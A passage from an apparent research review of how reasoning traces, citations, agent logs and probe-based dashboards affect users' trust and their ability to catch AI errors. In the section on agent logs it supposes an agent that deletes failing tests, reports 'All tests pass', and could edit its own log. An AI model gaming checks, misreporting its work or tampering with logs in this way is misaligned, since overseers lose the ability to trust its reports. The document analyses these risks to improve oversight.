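Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people in the US to answer ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI assistant at least once per question. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full reasoning trace. The researchers had chosen questions so that the AI got exactly five right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

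| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| AUC of participants' confidence | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Participants' confidence predicted which of their answers were right only slightly better than guessing, as measured by AUC, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

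The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. The summary made people trust the AI more without improving their answers. People who saw the summary took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for those who saw only the answer, although they spent some of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret, and it doesn't show that a full trace is worse than a summary of the same trace. GPT-5's raw trace isn't available, so participants in this group used gpt-oss-20b instead. The two models got the same number of questions right, but they may have differed in style and in how convincing their mistakes were. The full trace also came before the answer, which stayed hidden until the participant pressed a button. The researchers hoped this would encourage people to think for themselves,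 and they argue that it makes the lower score more striking. But participants could move on without seeing the AI's answer.

The full-trace group overestimated their scores the most, by 2.44 questions compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. All three groups gave similar estimates, so the difference arose because the full-trace group got fewer questions right. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistook a pleasant interaction for a good performance. Participants who found the AI more interesting and exciting did overestimate their scores more. But they rated the AI after finishing the questions, so those who thought they had done well may have rated it more highly for that reason.

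Participants' own descriptions suggest that the reasoning often replaced their thinking. Of those shown full traces, 35% mainly took the AI's answers, while 21% worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. Of those shown summaries, 28% mainly took the AI's answers and 29% worked out their own first. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down".

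### When the user knows something the model does not

A loan officer who has met an applicant may know things that are not in the file. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the right decision depended on a formula that participants did not see:

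score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

A higher score meant that hiring the candidate was more likely to be right. A candidate with ratings of 5, 5 and 1 gets 5 + 6 + 1.5 = 12.5, while one with ratings of 3, 3 and 5 gets 3 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 14.1. The AI had no access to the third rating, personality fit, so it would have wrongly favoured the first candidate.

Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, they saw the same two ratings as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, they decided, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

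| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two stages | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group sensibly relied on the AI less once they had more information than it did. But those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy rose by less. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to how often they agreed with the AI. This suggests that the mere presence of reasoning persuaded them, or that the first argument had most of the effect.

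The effect was modest. A four-point rise in agreement is less than one extra decision in 20. The smaller rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people who saw the reasoning made worse decisions in the second stage. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first stage, when it was right to rely on the AI, and a group that starts higher can gain less and still finish at the same level.

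The reasoning in this experiment was also more orderly than a raw trace. The researchers rewrote Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning as three lines of argument that all led to the same recommendation, and the brief version contained only the first. A trace that kept its false starts might have been less persuasive.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues tested people who could not easily check the AI's answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, and gave them difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

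One group saw only the answer, a second saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments after R1 had answered, so they can't be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

Suppose an assistant wrongly says that the Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to explain refusals. The argument for this answer might be that the Act is about disclosure, and a reason is a kind of disclosure. The argument against it might be that the Act mainly concerns the cost of credit. This gives a reader who doesn't know the law a specific point to consider. But showing both arguments means giving an argument against every right answer too, which could make people too suspicious.

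The main measure was what Palod and colleagues call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers that people judged right / all answers that people judged right

They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, and that only two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures contradict both conclusions. The last row of the table below gives discrimination, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

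| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Discrimination | 6 points | 21 points | 15 points | 16 points | 21 points |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when participants saw only the answer. Per 100 right and 100 wrong answers, that group accepted about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so its false trust was about 47% (54 / 114). The full-trace group accepted 75 right ones and also 54 wrong ones, so its false trust was 42%. Palod and colleagues say in a footnote that the answer-only rate was high because participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations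 helped participants.

Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers. People told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the full trace and with the two-sided arguments. Those who saw the trace accepted more right answers, while those who saw both arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The two-sided arguments are therefore better when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, as it might be with medical advice.

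The groups were too small to support a ranking. Each made about 200 judgements, half of them on wrong answers. The difference in discrimination between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 19 even if we treat every judgement as independent. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the true margin is probably wider. The two-sided arguments look promising, but this experiment can't establish that they work.

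Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and for 57% of the actual traces. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). They seem to have taken a clear trace as a sign that the answer was right, though it was not a reliable sign.

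### Finding a mistake in the steps

A user who reads the reasoning might catch a mistake they would miss if shown only the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out the reasoning. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic or factual problems. The original solutions all reached the right answer, but the researchers planted one mistake in some of them.

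| Format | Preferred overall | Planted mistakes located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

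Plans were the most popular format, but participants located far more mistakes in plain steps. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation. They located most of the mistakes in it, but they also raised the most false alarms, which are reports of a mistake in a sound solution.

These percentages rest on very few judgements. The false alarm rates for plain steps and smaller problems are consistent with two false alarms in 26 solutions and five in 24, respectively. The mistakes were also not evenly matched across formats, because on the factual problems the researchers planted them only in the smaller-problem and template formats. The advantage of plain steps in locating mistakes is large enough to take seriously over plans, but not over smaller problems.

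In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people read answers to factual questions along with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. Some saw the reasoning with the answer, some after a delay, and some only if they pressed a button. Timing made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Whether people accepted an answer depended more on how certain the reasoning sounded than on whether it was flawed. They accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it had no such statement and 84% when it expressed doubt. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. But rejecting an answer because of flawed reasoning could be a mistake. In one example, the assistant correctly said that Miami is not on the West Coast, but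 its reasoning first put Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that error would have reached the wrong conclusion.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in explanations of moral judgements. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short text, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

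| | Sound reasoning | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said there was an error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Trust in the AI | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

People had much more trouble noticing that something was missing than noticing something false. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because some missing steps seemed too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common flaw they found in the reasoning of six current models. This is a particular concern with summaries, which leave out steps by design and give the reader no way of knowing which omissions matter.

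Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their trust barely changed. Park and colleagues describe this as confident wording suppressing scrutiny. But the rates are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so they appear to include sound ones, and confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms.

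People who missed a planted mistake trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23). Those who noticed a mistake rated their trust at 1.99. The researchers didn't control who noticed, so people who already distrusted the AI may have looked harder for mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they compared the reasoning with different things. In Palod and colleagues' study, the group shown only the AI's answer faced problems beyond their knowledge and did little better than guessing, so almost any relevant text could have helped. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the answer-only group could work on the questions themselves and already did better than the AI, so a long trace could more easily do harm by distracting people. Chen and colleagues' participants had made a decision before they saw any reasoning.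 The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Park and colleagues had no answer-only group, so they compare how people respond to different versions of the reasoning.

The tasks also differed in whether reading the steps could expose the problem. Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged about four steps, and a reader who can do arithmetic can check the sums. In the hiring experiment, each step could be sensible given the two ratings the AI had, but the AI lacked a fact that participants had to remember to add themselves.

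Palod and colleagues' participants said in advance how familiar each problem was. When they thought they might solve the problem with more time, they correctly judged 47% of answers shown without an explanation, 62% of those shown with a full trace, and 64% of those shown with arguments for and against. When they said they already knew the answer, they correctly judged 80% of answers without an explanation and did no better with any explanation. These subgroups are even smaller than the original groups, but it makes sense that reasoning would help most when the reader can follow it and doesn't already know the answer.

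How often the AI is right matters too. Fernandes and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both used sets in which half the AI's answers were wrong, which makes overreliance easy to detect but is a much higher error rate than a current model has on everyday questions. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues found, whatever the model's accuracy. They would judge this many of 100 answers correctly:

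| | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50 | 59 |
| Full trace | 55 | 72 |
| For and against | 57 | 66 |

The two-sided arguments do slightly better with the poor model, and the full trace does better with the good model because it leads people to accept more right answers. In practice, people would probably trust the model more as they noticed it was usually right. With the good model, accepting every answer would still beat all three, as it did for the loan officer.

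## Do citations and action logs show what an answer rests on?

A reasoning trace gives the reader only the model's own text. Citations and action logs refer to things outside that text, such as a web page or an edited file, which the reader can open and inspect. To know what a cited sentence rests on, the reader needs to know both whether the source supports the sentence and whether the model used the source to write it.

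Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also affected what the model wrote. Suppose an assistant tells the loan applicant that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, and links to a page that gives that year. If the model took the year from the page, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model learned the year in training and then picked a page that mentions it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The applicant sees the same link in both cases.

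A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to check the year. Faithfulness matters more when the sources disagree, because a model that already has an answer may cite a page that supports it and omit one that contradicts it. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be so complex that readers struggle to judge whether they support a claim.

Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Others search first and give the model the passages along with the question, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can then write each sentence and its citation together, which makes it possible, but not certain, that the cited passage is the one the model used.

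### Testing whether the model used the source

A researcher could test whether the answer rests on the cited page by changing 1974 to 1976 on that page and asking the question again. If the model now writes 1976, the page affected the answer. If it still writes 1974 and cites the same page, it did not take the year from there.

Removing the page is less informative. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the page, or may have used it the first time and another source the second time. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model that loses its evidence can still use other documents or its memory.

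They also propose adding irrelevant text, which should not change the citations. They tried this on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked that passage at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

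These figures need a comparison without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, when they repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

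| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant but uncited, three Wikipedia-based datasets | 9% to 15% | 0% |
| Relevant but uncited, web dataset | 3% | 0% |
| Already cited for another sentence | 79% to 90% | 100% |

The last row uses a looser count, in which a citation anywhere in the answer was enough. This row does not show widespread post-rationalisation, because the model cited all of these passages anyway. Wallat and colleagues had no such comparison, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

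A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the original one was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage the first time and attached the wrong label the second time. The planted words may even have supported the answer a little, since they followed a sentence about the Joker. The test still shows that a few matching words can be enough to make the model cite a passage.

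Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. All the models received a fixed set of passages, so the results may not apply to agents that do their own searching.

### How often does the source support the claim?

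In 2023, even the best systems on the ALCE benchmark fully supported only about half of their answers with citations, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). Models of that period also often invented references. Links now usually work, but the linked page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the AI-written summaries that Google showed above the results into 98,020 claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected Google's summaries for 3,481 health questions in September 2026. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers and trials in three models' answers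 to biomedical research questions.

| Audit | Material | Share the sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries, trending searches | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries, health questions | About 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 commercial models | 39% to 77% of cited claims, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical answers | 37% of citations fully, 47% partly |

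Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and did not address 7.0%. One summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that does not enter orbit. In the health study, a summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

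The two studies of Google got different results partly because they used different queries. The health questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical trending search. The methods also differed. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. Agnoli and colleagues could score only about half of the statements they collected. Their automated checker was often too strict, and the 57% figure includes a correction for this.

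Onweller and colleagues' figures may be too low because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it may not have been meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for research agents on a 2025 benchmark. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), checking only the beginning of a source inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Results also depend on whether partial support counts. The citations in *OpenBioRQ* look 84% reliable if it does and 37% if it doesn't.

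Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Onweller and colleagues varied how many actions, such as searches, an agent could take. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a user who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

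Readers also can't use citations to check claims that lack them. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of all statements in the health summaries were factual claims without a citation. Some summaries had no citations, which was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

An answer can also be well supported by its sources and still be wrong, because a model can accurately repeat a source's mistake. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro (in 97.8% of responses, compared with 84.7%) but was right less often (85.0% of the time, compared with 93.7%). Across the six, citing more often was not significantly related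 to accuracy, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a relation.

### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested sources and explanations separately. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Kim and colleagues used "explanation" to mean details supporting the answer, without assuming that those details described how the model had reached it.

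| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination | −11 points | −5 points | 5 points | 3 points |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The negative figures arose because the researchers picked questions most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

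Sources alone would not always produce the best decisions. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. The sources in the experiment were also mostly accurate and relevant, and the audits suggest users can't count on that.

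People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One response placed more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But only three responses contained a contradiction, and the questions they answered may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also make people reject right answers.

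Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer more than half the time.

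### Trust without checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants the links came from a web search based on the answer, and for others they were drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. All the citations were added after the answer was generated, so none could have been faithful.

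Answers with citations got higher trust ratings, and five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues say that even random citations raised trust, but their reported results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations people had checked. The average ratings there were 7.55 and 7.73, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

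The display gives a better reason to think that random citations can raise trust. Each citation was a number in brackets, and the web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the number. People did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. For the other answers, they saw the same numbers whether the links were relevant or random, so they could not have reacted to the difference.

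A more detailed display can reduce trust without changing what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that splits a model's answers and their source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The researchers asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to improve two model-written texts about Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source citations for the other.

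| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability both fell significantly, but participants kept about as much of the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people had too little time and attention left to act on their doubts. But their measure of reliance counts changed words, so rewriting a sound paragraph for style affects it far more than correcting one wrong figure. Participants could therefore have fixed more errors with PaperTrail while keeping about as much of the text. Language models did part of the matching between claims and papers, so the markings could be wrong.

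### How often people look at the sources

People seem to check sources less in everyday use than in experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. In about 1% of visits to a results page with a Google AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources. The figure covers only the next page they opened and the first three sources, so it misses some later checks. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a small study of nine assistants, 12 students had to judge whether answers were accurate. They opened about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any of the assistants.

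| Situation | How often people checked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary searches with a Google AI summary | Clicked a source in about 1% of visits |
| Asking a chatbot their own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Moved the mouse over a citation for 10% of answers |
| Judging ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicked about 12% of references |
| Answering difficult questions (Kim and colleagues) | Clicked a source for 26% of answers |

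The rows measure different things, so they can't give an exact ranking. But the lowest rate comes from the only study that didn't set people a task, and many of their searches probably mattered little to them.

People can also question an answer by replying to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of assistant answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. This percentage is weak evidence of how often people check answers outside the conversation, because the records don't include clicks or separate searches. It also excludes people who stopped after the answer.

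The questioning was uneven. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weaker check than consulting an independent source, because the reply comes from the model that made the claim.

Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. Correcting for false alarms in their word search lowers the first figure to about 21%, and some links were missing from the saved conversations. Even so, an answer can easily appeal to authority without giving the user a source to open.

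### Plans, logs and reports from agents

An agent may work for hours and take hundreds of actions, so its user can't rely on checking a few links. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to change the software that writes refusal letters, so that each letter names the factor that lowered the applicant's score the most. The employee could see four displays.

| Display | What it might contain | Who produces it |
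|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find the code that picks the reason, rewrite it, run the tests" | The model, before it acts |
| Live list of actions | "Editing reasons.py", "Running tests" | Software if it prints the actual commands, the model if it describes them |
| Log with file changes | Commands, their results, and every line added or deleted | Software around the model |
| Final report | "Letters now name the main reason. All tests pass." | The model, after it acts |

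Now suppose the new code fails three of the bank's 40 tests. The agent deletes those three tests, runs the other 37 and writes that all tests pass. That sentence is literally true, and the work appears to match the plan. The live list might show "Updating tests", which sounds harmless. Of the four displays, only the log clearly reveals the problem, because it records the three failures and the deleted lines.

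A plan still helps prevent mistakes. If it includes sending corrected letters to past applicants, the employee can object before any letter goes out. But a plan records what the model proposed, so a user needs the log to check whether the agent followed it. A live list of actions lets someone who is watching stop an action in progress. It often mixes a record of what happened with the model's own account. In a progress note such as "Editing reasons.py to fix the ranking", software can confirm which file changed, but the stated purpose comes from the model.

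Even a log made by software can have gaps. If the agent runs a script that changes 50 files, a list of commands may show only the script's name. Comparing the files before and after the script runs reveals the changes, but not an email that the script sent. An agent that can edit the log could remove entries, so the software needs to store the log where the agent can't edit it. A complete log still can't show why the agent deleted the tests.

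For research tasks, a log can help test whether a citation is faithful. If the agent wrote a sentence before first opening the page it cites, it can't have based the sentence on reading that page. If it opened the page earlier, the page may have affected the sentence, but the log can't confirm that it did. A list of sources can't replace the log. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work distinguishing the pages that assistants appear to visit from those they cite, and warns against treating displayed citations as a complete account of what the system retrieved.

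None of the experiments described here asked people to supervise an agent, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people would catch the deleted tests. Lim and colleagues showed that people can find mistakes when they have a few plain steps to read, but an agent's log is far longer. At ten seconds per entry, a log of 300 actions would take 50 minutes to read. PaperTrail's users were experts with a detailed display, and they still kept about as much of the draft. Many people would probably read the agent's report and skip the log.

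Designers could link each statement in the report to the matching log entries, so that clicking "All tests pass" opens the test results. But if the model chooses the links, it can link to the successful run of 37 tests and leave out the earlier failures. Ordinary software could instead list every deleted test beside the report, even those the report omits. Such software would catch only the kinds of change its designer had thought to look for.

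## Can readings of a model's internal state be shown to users?

An action log can show that an agent deleted three tests but not why, and the agent's explanation may be false. Some researchers therefore use a second program to turn the model's internal numbers, called activations, into a label, a percentage or a sentence.

The simplest such program is a probe, a small classifier. To build one that detects whether a user is wealthy, a researcher would:

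1. Collect conversations with users who are known to be wealthy or not.
2. Run the language model on each one and record its activations at a fixed point.
3. Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations.
4. Record the activations at the same point in a new conversation and show the classifier's output.

A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

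p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With activations of 0.5, −1 and 2 and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to estimate when a model had settled on its answer.

### TalkTuner's estimate of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat interface with a panel that shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can also set an estimate to 100% or 0% and have the model answer again. The estimates come from probes, which need access to the model's activations, so TalkTuner runs on an open-weight model, LLaMa2Chat-13B.

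The researchers couldn't find enough real conversations with reliable labels, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900, with instructions to make each one reflect a trait of the user, such as gender. They then added "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of a conversation and recorded the 5,120 activations at that point. They trained a probe for each category on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

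The added words might lead the model to infer the user's gender, so these "reading" probes can't show that the information was already present in the model when it answered. Chen and colleagues built a second set, the "control" probes, from activations recorded at the end of the user's last message, just before the reply.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
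| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the conversation itself gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

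If the ceiling is 0.75, a score of 0.60 covers 77% of the distance from floor to ceiling when the floor is 0.10, but only 25% when the floor is 0.55. Garg re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the claim that they represent their users' demographics. Some held up against a floor calculated from the text alone, but the text largely explained others. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that TalkTuner's model had inferred anything about its users beyond what their words made obvious.

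### Information that is present but not used

Even an accurate probe may show users something that had no effect on the answer. For example, a model's activations might encode a loan applicant's age, inferred from her writing, even though her age doesn't affect the advice she gets. A panel reading "Age: 18–64" would then be true of the model's internal state but misleading as an explanation of the advice.

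Researchers have found many cases where a probe can read information from a model's internal state that the model did not use in its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, so the information was in the model's final layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some activations that no longer affected the output. The study also found that changing certain earlier activations altered the output, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

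A better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work that removed the information a probe had found, and showed that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the task. Chen and colleagues instead added to the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × probe's weights

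In the toy example, adding the weights to the activations once gives 1.5, −0.5 and 2.6 and raises the reading from 77% to 94%. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so the evidence has to come from whether the model's answers also change.

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for example one pushed towards "female" and the other towards "male", and asked GPT-4 to tell which was which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

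| GPT-4 matched the answers correctly | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the reading probes' weights | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Using the control probes' weights | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some changes affected the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

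These results are much better evidence of faithfulness than the probes' accuracy, and Garg's objection doesn't apply to them. But they show only that the information can affect answers, not that it affected a particular one. The researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the attribute, and a large change to the model's internal state may put it in a state that no real conversation would produce. Chen and colleagues also trained separate probes for reading the user's attributes, and the control probes worked better for changing answers. A user who changes a setting is therefore not directly testing the number on the screen.

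### What people did with TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues watched 19 people use TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology. After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about the users' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often about men (70%) than about women (59%).

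An estimate can be wrong about the user and still be faithful to the model, so the 78% figure doesn't measure faithfulness. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed the model's estimate of his gender as female. This mistaken estimate plausibly explains the suggestions.

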